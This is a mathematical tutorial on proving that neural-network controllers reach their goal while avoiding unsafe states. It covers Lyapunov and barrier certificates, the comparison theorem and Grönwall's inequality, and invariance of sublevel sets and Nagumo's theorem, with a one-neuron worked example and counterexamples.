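# Proving that a learned controller reaches its goal safely: Lyapunov and barrier functions and the comparison theorem

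## What has to be proved about a learned controller?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands to it. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the software that keeps a drone level. Control theory describes the system by its *state* and its *dynamics*. The state x is a list of numbers that together determine how the system will move next (for a pendulum, the angle and the angular speed). The dynamics are an equation x' = f(x, u) for the rate of change of the state under the command u. The controller is a function π from states to commands, so u = π(x).

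Engineers traditionally wrote π themselves, starting from a model of the system. Increasingly, they train a neural network instead, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the resulting behaviour scores well. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical uses. But a good score doesn't guarantee safety. According to *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026), safety is only a soft constraint in most neural controllers. It may be a term in the loss or reward, for example, where the other terms can outweigh it.

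After training, π is a fixed function, and substituting it into the dynamics gives the *closed-loop system* x' = F(x), with F(x) = f(x, π(x)). A *trajectory* is a solution x(t) of this equation from some starting state x(0). If F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in F is at most a constant times the change in x, each starting state has at most one trajectory.

An example with one state variable and one neuron is enough to show the whole argument. The plant (the control engineer's word for the thing under control) is x' = x + u. With u = 0 it is unstable, and a deviation of 0.1 grows to 1 in about 2.3 time units. The controller is u = −2 tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1 that many networks use in their neurons. The closed-loop system is x' = x − 2 tanh(x). Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the system behaves like x' = −x and returns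 to zero. Far from zero, the command saturates at size 2 while the drift x keeps growing, so the controller can't bring the state back to zero. The weight −2 is hand-picked here, but the proof would be the same if training had produced it, because the proof depends only on the function π.

### The requirement

Three sets of states define the task. The *initial set* X₀ contains the states the system may start from, the *unsafe set* X_u contains the states it must not enter, and the *goal set* X_g contains the states it must reach. The *safe set* is everything outside X_u. In the example, X₀ is |x| ≤ 1.5, X_u is |x| ≥ 1.8 and X_g is |x| ≤ 0.1.

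*Reach-while-avoid* requires every trajectory from X₀ to enter the goal set X_g in finite time without first touching the unsafe set X_u. That is, for every x(0) in X₀ there is a finite T such that x(T) is in X_g and x(t) is outside X_u for all t from 0 to T. The smallest such T is the *entry time*. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives this definition and warns that a trajectory can satisfy it even if it enters the goal, leaves and then runs into an unsafe state.

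The name has different meanings in different papers. Zhou and colleagues use it for a stronger property, in which the system must eventually stay in the goal and must always avoid the unsafe set. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), "goal-reaching" means that the distance to the goal set tends to zero, which can happen without the system ever entering the set. For example, a state that moves as x(t) = 0.1 + e^(−t) gets arbitrarily close to the goal |x| ≤ 0.1 but never enters it. A state that converges to a point in the interior of the goal set does enter the set, and Zhou and colleagues use this step.

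### Why simulation does not settle it

Simulating the example from x = 1.5 gives a trajectory that reaches 0.1 after about 3.9 time units without entering an unsafe state. That is evidence about one trajectory, and X₀ contains infinitely many starting states. A fine grid of starts still leaves gaps, and reasoning across a gap requires a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can move apart, which the runs do not supply. In the example, the drift and the command balance exactly at |x| ≈ 1.915, so a run from 1.91 returns to the goal while a run from 1.92 grows without limit. (Both starts are unsafe states, so they do not count against this controller, but they show how differently two neighbouring trajectories can behave.) With a single state variable, the two runs from 1.5 and −1.5 are nearly enough, since trajectories cannot cross and every other start lies between them. This argument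 no longer works with two state variables.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* describes a typical case.

The 2021 paper concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Simulated runs from nine starting positions all stayed on the runway and converged to a place near its centre. According to the paper, this supports the safety claim but does not guarantee it.

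Sometimes the missing cases are unsafe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) analyses two neural networks trained in a simulator to drive on a highway. It reports numerous counterexamples, states in which the network's command breaks the conditions for safe driving. The paper attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between the simulator and the written specification, and more runs in the same simulator are a poor way to find such a mismatch.

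Sampled runs can support a weaker claim than "no trajectory from X₀ touches X_u". The method in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) gives each of H test runs a score, sorts the scores in ascending order and takes number ⌈(1 − δ)(H + 1)⌉ as a threshold. A new run then scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that it comes from the same source as the test runs. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. A δ below 0.01 would require a 100th score, so it needs more than 99 runs. The method therefore gives a probability for the next run, which is good enough for many purposes, but no finite number of runs brings δ down to zero.

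### From trajectories to an inequality

The way out is to stop following trajectories. Take a differentiable function V that assigns one number to each state, and consider how that number changes as the system moves. By the chain rule,

d/dt V(x(t)) = ∇V(x(t)) · x'(t) = ∇V(x(t)) · F(x(t)).

The right-hand side depends on the current state and on nothing else. This justifies defining, at every state x, the *derivative along trajectories*

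V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x),

which many authors call the Lie derivative. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and F is the velocity of the system, so a negative V̇ means that the system is moving downhill on V. Computing V̇ at a state takes a gradient, one evaluation of the network and a dot product. Nobody has to solve the differential equation. And if V̇ is negative at every state of some region, then V is falling along every trajectory for as long as that trajectory is in the region, including all the trajectories that nobody simulated.

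A *certificate function* is a scalar function of the state whose checked properties imply a claim about all trajectories. The check covers a bounded region X, the *verified domain*, and the certificate implies nothing outside X. In the example, X is the interval |x| ≤ 1.8.

The oldest kind of certificate is the *Lyapunov function*. Edwards and colleagues define it for a single goal state x* by requiring that V(x*) = 0 and that, at every other state of the domain, V is positive and V̇ is negative. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, because a system that keeps dissipating energy eventually comes to rest. When the goal is a set rather than a point, V must be smallest in the goal set and decrease along trajectories outside it. The inequality that requires V̇ to be negative is called the *decrease condition*.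 It ranges in strength from V̇ < 0 to V̇ ≤ −γ, with one fixed γ > 0 for all states concerned, and the choice strongly affects how much one can conclude.

A *barrier function* B deals with safety alone. It is at most zero on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones, and Ḃ is negative wherever B = 0. The system can therefore cross the set B = 0 only toward the side that contains the initial states, so it cannot reach the unsafe states from there. B may rise and fall elsewhere, so a safe system may never approach its goal. Some authors reverse the sign and make the function positive on the safe side. With either sign, the certificate applies only to one particular unsafe set. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start from a certified controller that meets a new obstacle after deployment.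 The old barrier function may be negative or zero at the obstacle, in which case it does not prove that the system will avoid a collision.

The *sublevel set* Ω_c is the set of states where V is at most c. If V is pictured as a landscape, Ω_c is everything at or below height c. A set is *forward-invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves it. We hope that a falling V makes its sublevel sets forward-invariant, because then one function can help prove both that the controller reaches its goal and that it stays safe. Dawson and colleagues note that every Lyapunov function V gives a family of barrier functions V − c, one for each sublevel set, with the contour V = c as the boundary.

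Lyapunov's theory is more than a century old, but finding a suitable V usually took manual work and luck until researchers began training neural networks to find one. Jin and colleagues were among the early groups to learn a controller, a barrier function and a Lyapunov-like function together. By 2022 there was enough of this work for Dawson and colleagues to survey it, and researchers have since moved on to larger systems and to repairing certificates after deployment.

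When V is learned from data, training tests the inequalities at sampled states. As Dawson and colleagues stress, zero violations on the samples is only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. But the remaining question is much simpler than the original one, because it concerns the sign of an explicit function over a bounded region and doesn't involve time or a differential equation. Existing software can settle such questions for all states at once. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes training the network on samples and then requiring a solver with access to the full model to confirm the result. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, treat both Lyapunov and barrier conditions as inequalities of this kind. Large problems are still difficult to verify, and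 Akinwande and colleagues, who verify closed loops by a different method, call scalability the central obstacle.

### The certificate for the example

For the one-neuron system the certificate is V(x) = x². Its gradient is 2x, so

V̇(x) = 2x · (x − 2 tanh(x)) = 2x² − 4x tanh(x).

The sets of the task turn into thresholds on V. The starts |x| ≤ 1.5 are exactly the sublevel set Ω_2.25, the goal |x| ≤ 0.1 is exactly Ω_0.01, and the unsafe states are those with V ≥ 3.24. Some values, which are the same for −x as for x:

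| \|x\| | V | V̇ | where this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.020 | edge of the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.424 | |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.046 | |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.931 | edge of the starts |
| 1.8 | 3.24 | −0.337 | edge of the unsafe set |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | +0.288 | outside the verified domain |

The six rows are only samples, so by the standard set above they prove nothing about the states in between. In this example, those states can be checked by hand. For positive x, V̇ is negative exactly when tanh(x)/x is greater than 1/2. The curve of tanh starts at zero and bends downward for positive x, so the ratio tanh(x)/x shrinks as x grows, and only the far end of the domain needs checking. At x = 1.8 the ratio is 0.947/1.8, or about 0.526. So V̇ is negative at every state with 0 < |x| ≤ 1.8. A real network has thousands of neurons and no such simple shape, so the check needs software.

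We still have to prove two claims about the example. First, every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 1.5 keeps |x| ≤ 1.5 for all time, so it never comes near 1.8. Second, every such trajectory enters |x| ≤ 0.1 within a time we can compute from the decrease condition without simulation. Both proofs use the comparison theorem, which converts an inequality for V̇ into a bound on V(x(t)) at each time t.

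In outline, V falls along every trajectory outside the goal, so no trajectory from the starting set can rise past V = 2.25. Each one must therefore come down to the goal level, V = 0.01.

Each of these inferences needs assumptions. The inequality constrains a trajectory only at states where someone has checked it. A quantity can also decrease forever without getting close to 0.01. For example, 1 + e^(−t) always decreases but stays above 1.

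## What does the comparison theorem say, and why is it true?

Pick one trajectory x(t) of the closed-loop system and follow the certificate along it by setting v(t) = V(x(t)). The derivative v' is then V̇ at the current state. Suppose the decrease condition has the form V̇ ≤ φ(V), where φ is a function of a single number. Along the trajectory it becomes

v' ≤ φ(v).

We don't know v, because finding it would require solving for x(t) with a neural network in the loop. But the equation z' = φ(z) contains no network and only one unknown, and for the usual choices of φ we can solve it in a line or two of calculus. The comparison theorem lets us use z as an upper bound on v.

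*Comparison theorem.* Let v and z be differentiable on [0, T], and let φ be locally Lipschitz on an interval that contains all their values. If v' ≤ φ(v) and z' = φ(z) on [0, T], and v(0) ≤ z(0), then v(t) ≤ z(t) for every t in [0, T].

A function φ is *locally Lipschitz* if it is Lipschitz near each point, with a constant that may differ from point to point. Every continuously differentiable φ is locally Lipschitz. A single constant L works over the bounded range of values that v and z take on [0, T].

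The theorem requires z to exist on all of [0, T], which is easy to overlook. For example, the equation z' = z² with z(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1, so it gives no bound on v from t = 1 onward.

For the one-neuron system, V̇/V = 2 − 4 tanh(x)/x. This ratio rises with |x| and equals about −0.414 at |x| = 1.5, so V̇ ≤ −0.41V whenever |x| ≤ 1.5. A trajectory from x = 1.5 has v(0) = 2.25, and the theorem gives v(t) ≤ 2.25e^(−0.41t) for as long as |x| ≤ 1.5. Showing that the trajectory stays in this range requires a separate proof. At t = 2 the bound is 0.99, while the true value is about 0.33. The bound is loose because it uses the slowest relative rate of decrease in the interval, about 0.41, while the true rate near zero is close to 2.

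### The proof

At a moment when v = z, we have v' ≤ φ(v) = φ(z) = z', so v is not rising faster than z. This alone doesn't prove that v stays at or below z, because v could have the same value and slope as z and still exceed it immediately afterward. The Lipschitz condition rules that out.

Suppose v(t₁) > z(t₁) at some time t₁, and let w = v − z. Then w(0) ≤ 0 and w(t₁) > 0. Since w is continuous, there is a last time t₀ before t₁ at which w = 0, and w is positive from just after t₀ up to t₁. On that stretch

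w' = v' − z' ≤ φ(v) − φ(z) ≤ L(v − z) = Lw.

The first inequality is the hypothesis on v and z. The second is the Lipschitz condition, without absolute values because v > z there. So the gap w grows at most in proportion to its own size, and it starts from zero. To see that such a gap can't open at all, multiply by e^(−Lt) and differentiate:

(e^(−Lt) w)' = e^(−Lt) (w' − Lw) ≤ 0.

The product e^(−Lt)w therefore never increases between t₀ and t₁. It is zero at t₀, so it is at most zero at t₁, and this contradicts w(t₁) > 0. ∎

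The last step is *Grönwall's inequality*. The name covers a family of results, the simplest of which is that u' ≤ au implies u(t) ≤ e^(at)u(0), whatever the signs of a and u. *On the Gronwall Lemma* (2019) derives this by the same multiplication. Howard (2025), in *The Gronwall Inequality*, uses the inequality to bound how far apart the solutions of two different equations can drift.

In 1919, Thomas Grönwall proved an integral version and Sergey Chaplygin stated a comparison theorem for differential inequalities. Giuseppe Peano had an earlier inequality of this type, which Muldowney's *On an inequality of Peano* extends to functions that need not be continuous.

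The integral version assumes v(t) ≤ v(0) + ∫φ(v) ds instead of v' ≤ φ(v), and it needs φ to be nondecreasing. It is easy to misapply to certificates, because a decrease condition supplies a decreasing φ, such as φ(v) = −v. The lecture notes *Differential inequalities* include a counterexample for this φ, and a nonnegative one is also easy to build. Let v fall from 1 to 0 in the first 0.1 time units, stay at 0 until t = 5, and climb to 0.9 by t = 5.1. The integral of v up to then is 0.095, so v(t) ≤ 1 − ∫v ds holds throughout, yet v ends at 0.9 when the exponential bound e^(−5.1) is about 0.006. The differential inequality excludes this example because it forbids v to rise while v is positive.

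### Why φ has to be regular

The theorem can fail if φ is not Lipschitz, as with φ(v) = 2√|v|. The function v = t² satisfies v' = 2t = φ(v), the constant z = 0 satisfies z' = φ(z), and both start at zero. All the other hypotheses hold, but v exceeds z at every positive time. The proof fails at the step w' ≤ Lw, which here would be 2t ≤ Lt². This is false for all t between 0 and 2/L, however large L is.

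The same failure can make a barrier condition worthless. Suppose the system is x' = 1, which moves steadily to the right, and the barrier function is B(x) = x|x|, which is continuously differentiable, negative for x < 0 and positive for x > 0. Its derivative along trajectories is Ḃ = 2|x| = 2√|B|. Every trajectory that starts at x < 0 crosses the level B = 0 even though Ḃ = 0 there, so checking Ḃ only at that level cannot rule out a crossing.

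The equation z' = 2√|z| causes trouble because it has many solutions from z(0) = 0. A solution can stay at zero for any length of time and then leave along a parabola. The theorem holds for any continuous φ if we compare v with the *maximal solution*, the one that is at least as large as all the others at every time. In the example, the maximal solution is t², and v = t² does not exceed it. *Differential inequalities and extension of Lyapunov's method* (1964) describes this bound by the maximal solution as the fact on which Lyapunov's method basically depends.

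A second proof shows where the maximal solution comes from. *Differential inequalities* replaces the comparison equation by z_n' = φ(z_n) + 1/n, with the same starting value as z. If v ever got above z_n, then at the last moment before that when the two were equal, v would have to be rising at least as fast as z_n. This is impossible, because at that moment z_n rises at rate φ(v) + 1/n and v rises at most at rate φ(v). So v ≤ z_n for every n, and letting n go to infinity finishes the proof. The notes assume a differentiable φ, for which the z_n converge to the one solution z. If φ is only continuous, they converge from above to the maximal solution. With φ = 2√|z|, the extra 1/n makes each z_n leave zero immediately and keeps it above t².

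The first proof also works under a weaker assumption, because it uses the Lipschitz condition only in the form φ(v) − φ(z) ≤ L(v − z) for v > z. If φ is nonincreasing, the left side is never positive, so the inequality holds with L = 0, even where φ is infinitely steep.

### Three decrease conditions, solved

Most decrease conditions in use correspond to one of three choices of φ. The numerical columns below use z(0) = 1, ε = λ = k = 1, and μ = 1/2.

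| φ(z) | z(t), starting from z₀ | at t = 1 | at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ε | z₀ − εt | 0 | −1 |
| −λz | z₀e^(−λt) | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| −kz^μ, with 0 < μ < 1 | (z₀^(1−μ) − (1−μ)kt)^(1/(1−μ)), then 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two solutions come from integrating directly. For the third, differentiate z^(1−μ):

(z^(1−μ))' = (1−μ) z^(−μ) z' = −(1−μ)k.

So z^(1−μ) decreases linearly until it reaches zero at time z₀^(1−μ)/((1−μ)k), and z stays at zero from then on. The function −kz^μ is not Lipschitz at zero, because its slope is infinite there, but the comparison theorem still applies because the function is nonincreasing. Solutions can leave zero at any time under 2√|z| because it pushes them upward, whereas −kz^μ pushes them downward, so solutions from different starting values merge at zero.

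The exponential bound never reaches zero, but it falls below every positive level, which is enough when the goal is a set rather than a point. The constant rate gives a bound of −1 at t = 2. If the certificate is nonnegative everywhere, no trajectory can satisfy that bound, so the condition V̇ ≤ −ε must have stopped holding along the trajectory by t = 1 at the latest. The entry-time argument depends on this impossibility.

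### Certificates with corners

Many neural certificates use ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, s) and so have a corner at s = 0. A network built from them is continuous and piecewise linear, and V(x(t)) can fail to have a derivative when the trajectory meets a corner. The standard substitute is the *upper right Dini derivative*,

D⁺v(t) = limsup (v(t + h) − v(t))/h as h falls to 0,

the largest slope that v shows immediately after t. It always exists, though it may be infinite. For v(t) = |1 − t| at t = 1, the slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so there is no derivative, but D⁺v(1) = 1.

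The comparison theorem remains true if v is continuous and D⁺v ≤ φ(v) replaces v' ≤ φ(v). The proof with the extra 1/n needs no change, because it only examines what v does just after the moment of equality. *Differential inequalities* states the theorem for right-hand derivatives for this reason. Mathlib's *Grönwall's inequality*, part of the library of machine-checked mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, contains a related bound. If a continuous f starts at or below δ and its right-hand slope is at most Kf + ε, then after time s

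f ≤ δe^(Ks) + (ε/K)(e^(Ks) − 1).

Setting K = −λ and ε = 0 gives the exponential row of the table. Mathlib's theorem only requires a bound on the lower limit of the slopes just after each time, which is a weaker assumption than a bound on D⁺.

The theorem can fail if v is not continuous. Let v be 0 before t = 1 and 1 from then on. Its right-hand slope is zero at every time, including t = 1, so it satisfies D⁺v ≤ 0 and still jumps upward. It is also not enough, in general, for the inequality to hold at almost every time. The Cantor function is continuous and has slope zero at almost every time, yet it climbs from 0 to 1. Muldowney points out that Lakshmikantham's published proof of one such inequality assumes that the inequality holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, although the theorem itself is true.

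At a corner of a ReLU certificate V, the right-hand slope of V(x(t)) is its slope on a linear piece that the velocity F points into. It is therefore enough to check the decrease condition on each piece, including its edges.

Vrabie (2004) gives a similar condition, using lower Dini derivatives, for an equation to have solutions that stay between two given functions of time. Vrabie also lists five mathematicians who rediscovered Nagumo's closely related result in the 1960s and 1970s.

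### A version for theorem provers

Readers can miss a gap in a proof on paper, which is one reason to state the theorem in a language that software can check. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) states it in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for systems that mix differential equations with program steps. The logic's central formula, [x' = f(x) & Q]P, means that P holds at every state that the solution reaches while it stays inside the region Q.

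They bound a function h from below instead of bounding v from above. Setting h = −v turns one form into the other. Their scalar comparison axiom has three premises:

- h ≥ z at the start;
- η is locally Lipschitz;
- ḣ ≥ η(h, τ) along every run of the system, where τ is a clock with τ' = 1.

The conclusion is that h ≥ z along every run of the enlarged system, which has the extra equation z' = η(z, τ). Panja and Platzer derive the axiom from existing rules of the logic, so a user doesn't have to trust anything new.

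The extra variable z is a *differential ghost*, a quantity that is not part of the physical system and is added only for the proof. A ghost has to exist for as long as x does. If z blew up at t = 1, the enlarged system would have no runs past that time, and a statement about all its runs would not cover x after that.

The derivation of the axiom studies the quantity e^(kτ)(h − z), where k is the Lipschitz constant. Its derivative is

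e^(kτ)(k(h − z) + ḣ − η(z, τ)) ≥ e^(kτ)(k(h − z) + η(h, τ) − η(z, τ)).

If the right side is at least zero, the quantity never decreases. It starts at or above zero, so it stays there. Since e^(kτ) is positive, h ≥ z.

This argument has a gap because the Lipschitz condition makes the right side nonnegative only where h ≥ z, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. For example, with η = 0, k = 1, h = −1 and z = 0, the bracket equals −1. The printed derivation loses this restriction when it drops the absolute value signs. Starting the argument at the last time when h = z closes the gap. After that time, z − h is positive and (z − h)' ≤ k(z − h), so e^(−kτ)(z − h) cannot rise from zero. This is the proof given above, with the exponent's sign reversed from the printed version. The axiom is therefore true, but its formal derivation needs rewriting.

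The first worked example also contains a slip, and it is a good exercise in using the theorem. The system is

x₁' = −½(1 − r²)(r² − 2)x₁ − x₂,
x₂' = −½(1 − r²)(r² − 2)x₂ + x₁,

with r² = x₁² + x₂², and the claim is that a trajectory starting in the unit disc stays there. Let h = 1 − r², which is nonnegative exactly on the disc. The rotation terms cancel, which leaves

ḣ = (1 − r²)(r² − 2)r² = h(−1 − h)(1 − h) = h³ − h.

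Panja and Platzer write η(h) = h − h³, which has the wrong sign. At h = 0.5, ḣ is −0.375, so the required inequality ḣ ≥ η(h) = 0.375 is false. With η(h) = h³ − h, the inequality holds with equality. Since η(0) = 0, the constant z = 0 solves the comparison equation, so h(0) ≥ 0 implies h(t) ≥ 0. Trajectories inside the disc drift outward toward the circle but never cross it.

The same comparison with z = 0 accounts for *control barrier functions*, which engineers use to design controllers that keep a system safe. These functions are positive on the safe side, so h plays the role of −B. The defining condition is that at each safe state some admissible command u achieves

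ḣ + η(h) ≥ 0,

where η is strictly increasing and η(0) = 0. Panja and Platzer relax "strictly increasing" to "nondecreasing", call the resulting functions *comparison invariants*, and obtain control barrier functions as a special case. The zero at zero is what makes z = 0 a solution of z' = −η(z). The increase of η helps in designing controllers, but the safety argument doesn't use it. For a trained controller π the command is already fixed, so the question whether a suitable u exists disappears, and what remains is one inequality for the closed-loop system.

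Their definition requires the inequality only at states with h ≥ 0, but their proof rule requires it throughout Q. The rule's condition is the correct one. For x' = 1 and h = −x², the only state with h ≥ 0 is x = 0. The inequality holds there because ḣ = 0, but the system leaves that state at once.

Their cruise-control example shows the condition at work. A car at position x follows another at position x_l, which moves at constant speed v_l, and must keep at least a distance d_min behind it. The command u is the follower's speed. With h = x_l − x − d_min and η(h) = λh, the condition is v_l − u + λh ≥ 0, or

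u ≤ v_l + λh.

If the leader drives at 20 m/s, λ is 0.5 per second and the spare distance h is 10 metres, the follower may drive at up to 25 m/s. When h is zero, it may drive at up to 20 m/s. Comparison with z' = −λz gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt), so the spare distance may shrink but never reaches zero if it starts positive.

Handling several constraints at once requires a vector of functions, and the Lipschitz condition is then no longer enough. In Panja and Platzer's counterexample, h = (0, 0) for all time and η(y₁, y₂) = (−y₂, 0), so the inequality ḣ ≥ η(h) holds. But the comparison system started from (0, −1) has the solution z = (t, −1), whose first component exceeds h₁ for every t > 0. The theorem also needs *quasimonotonicity*, which means that raising the other components never lowers η_i. A single certificate function meets this condition automatically because it has no other components.

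When the dynamics, h and η are all polynomials, software can in principle decide the remaining inequalities exactly. This doesn't cover the one-neuron example, because tanh is not a polynomial. Panja and Platzer leave implementation in the theorem prover KeYmaera X to future work, so no machine has yet checked their derivations. *Theory Upper_Lower_Solution*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a closely related theorem that has been checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. It proves v ≤ z for locally Lipschitz φ from the strict inequality v' < φ(v) and v(0) ≤ z(0). The case v' ≤ φ(v) follows by applying the theorem with φ + ε in place of φ and letting ε shrink to zero.

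## Why can a trajectory not leave the safe sublevel set?

For the one-neuron system, the comparison theorem gave V(x(t)) ≤ 2.25e^(−0.41t), but only for as long as |x| ≤ 1.5. We know only that V falls at states inside the sublevel set, so it would be circular to argue that the trajectory stays inside because V keeps falling. The proof instead considers the moment at which the trajectory would have to leave.

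*Invariance theorem.* Let the verified domain X be closed and bounded, and let F be locally Lipschitz and V continuously differentiable on an open set that contains X. Fix a level c > 0, and let Ω_c be the set of states in X with V ≤ c. Suppose that

- V > c at every state on the boundary of X;
- V > c at every unsafe state in X;
- V̇ ≤ −λV at every state in Ω_c, for some λ > 0.

Then every trajectory that starts in Ω_c exists for all t ≥ 0, stays in Ω_c, never reaches an unsafe state, and satisfies V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−λt).

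*Proof.* Suppose a trajectory starts in Ω_c and is outside it at some later time. Let t* be the last time up to which it has stayed in Ω_c without a break. Since Ω_c is closed, x(t*) is still in it. The decrease condition holds at every state the trajectory visits between 0 and t*, so the comparison theorem applies on that interval and gives

v(t*) ≤ v(0)e^(−λt*) ≤ ce^(−λt*).

If t* > 0, the right side is less than c. The state x(t*) is not on the boundary of X, because V > c on the boundary. So x(t*) is in the interior of X with V strictly below c. By continuity, both facts remain true for a short time after t*, so the trajectory is still in Ω_c during that time, which contradicts the choice of t*.

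If t* = 0, the trajectory leaves immediately. Then V(x(0)) must equal c, since otherwise the same continuity argument applies. But at such a state V̇ ≤ −λc < 0, so V drops below c at once and the trajectory stays in Ω_c after all. (With c = 0 this step would fail, because V̇ could be zero.) Since Ω_c contains no unsafe states, the trajectory never touches one. ∎

The proof leaves out one claim, that the trajectory exists for all time. It follows from the boundedness of Ω_c, as explained below.

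In the example, we can choose c = 2.25 because V is at least 3.24 on the boundary of X and at every unsafe state. The theorem then applies with the rate λ = 0.41 found earlier, so the bound on V holds for all t ≥ 0. Taking square roots gives |x(t)| ≤ 1.5e^(−0.205t) for every start with |x| ≤ 1.5.

A higher level, such as c = 3.2, would also work. It enlarges the invariant set to |x| ≤ 1.79 but lowers the guaranteed rate λ to about 0.11. The level cannot exceed about 3.67, the value of V at |x| ≈ 1.915, however large the domain is, because trajectories that start beyond that point diverge.

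### A sublevel set that touches the edge of the domain

The system x' = −1 on the domain X = [−1, 1], with V(x) = x + 1, has V̇ = −1 everywhere. Since V ≤ 2 on X, it follows that V̇ ≤ −V/2. For c = 1, the sublevel set is [−1, 0]. A trajectory from x = 0 reaches −1 at t = 1 and then leaves the domain, even though V decreases the whole time. If there is an obstacle at x = −2, the trajectory hits it at t = 2.

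The decrease condition held everywhere it was checked. But V = 0 at the edge x = −1, so the assumption that V > c on the boundary of X is false. The trajectory left X while V was decreasing.

The verification must therefore include the boundary inequality. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) lists it among the conditions that dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, can check for a neural certificate.

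In some tasks, the unsafe set includes the whole edge of the domain, so the edge needs no separate condition. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller and a barrier function B together, and their guarantee covers a trajectory only while it stays in the domain. In one of their examples, a car has to follow a straight path. Its state consists of its distance d from the path and its heading error θ. The domain is |d| ≤ 6, |θ| ≤ 7π/10, and the unsafe set is everything in the domain outside |d| ≤ 5, |θ| ≤ π/2. The unsafe states surround the safe ones, so the car can't leave the domain without first crossing them. Since B must be positive on unsafe states, it is positive on the edge of the domain.

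### An unbounded sublevel set

Now let x' = x² and V(x) = 1/(1 + x²), on the domain x ≥ 1/2. With c = 1/2, the sublevel set is x ≥ 1. At the only boundary state, x = 1/2, V is 0.8, which is above c. The derivative along trajectories is

V̇ = −2x³/(1 + x²)² = −(2x³/(1 + x²)) V,

and the factor 2x³/(1 + x²) is at least 1 when x ≥ 1. So V̇ ≤ −V on the whole sublevel set, and every assumption holds except that X is unbounded. The trajectory from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

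This trajectory never leaves Ω_c, but it stops existing at t = 1. Many definitions of invariance, including the one in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), require only that a trajectory stay in the set for as long as it exists, so Ω_c counts as invariant. That is a poor guarantee for a controller because it doesn't cover any time after t = 1.

If Ω_c is compact (closed and bounded), a trajectory that stays in it exists for all future time. The function F is continuous, so |F| has a maximum M on Ω_c, and the state can't move faster than M while it is there. Suppose the trajectory existed only up to a finite time T. Between two times s and t before T, it moves a distance of at most M|t − s|, so x(t) tends to a limit as t approaches T. The limit is in Ω_c because Ω_c is closed. Solving the differential equation again from this limit extends the trajectory past T,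 which contradicts the assumption.

When X is a bounded box, as in most verification work, the sublevel sets are automatically compact. For certificates on the whole state space, Liu ensures compactness by using the form V_p(x)e^(G(x)), where V_p is a fixed function with compact sublevel sets and G is a network of tanh neurons. A tanh network has bounded output, so e^(G(x)) is at least some m > 0. Any state where the certificate is at most c therefore has V_p ≤ c/m, so the certificate's sublevel sets are compact whatever weights training produces.

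### Checking only the boundary

A trajectory that leaves a set must cross its boundary, so it seems enough to check the states on the boundary. Mitio Nagumo published a theorem on this idea in 1942. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it from German in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

*Nagumo's theorem*, in its modern form, applies to any closed set S when F is locally Lipschitz. A short step along the velocity from a state x in S leads to x + hF(x). S is forward-invariant if and only if, at every x in S, the distance from x + hF(x) to S, divided by h, tends to zero as h shrinks to zero. This condition always holds in the interior, because a short enough step ends in S. On the boundary it means that the velocity points inward or along the set. *A structure theorem for shape functions defined on submanifolds* (2016) states the same condition by requiring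 the velocity to be a tangent direction, which is a limit of (xₙ − x)/tₙ for states xₙ in S that approach x and positive numbers tₙ that shrink to zero.

Nagumo's theorem needs the Lipschitz condition on F. If F is only continuous, Nagumo's paper proves that at least one trajectory from each state stays in S for a while, but others may leave. For x' = 2√|x| and the set x ≤ 0, the distance test succeeds at x = 0 because the velocity there is zero, but only one of the many solutions from that point, x(t) = 0, stays in the set. The exit argument for Ω_c applies to each trajectory separately and doesn't require uniqueness, because V is strictly decreasing at the level c.

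Control engineers usually describe S by a barrier function, as the set where B ≤ 0. Where ∇B is not zero, it points straight out of the set, and Nagumo's condition becomes

Ḃ ≤ 0 at every state with B = 0.

This translation fails where ∇B is zero. Take x' = 1 and B(x) = x³. Then Ḃ = 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the inequality holds there, but every trajectory that starts at a negative x crosses into x > 0. The gradient of x³ is zero at x = 0, so Ḃ = ∇B · F is zero there whichever way the system moves. Nagumo's distance test gives the right answer, because a step of length h from x = 0 lands at distance h from the set x ≤ 0, and the ratio is 1. The function B(x) = x describes the same set and has Ḃ = 1 at the boundary, which violates the inequality. The earlier example x|x| had the same defect and also lacked a second derivative at zero, but x³ is infinitely differentiable, so requiring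 more smoothness does not fix the problem.

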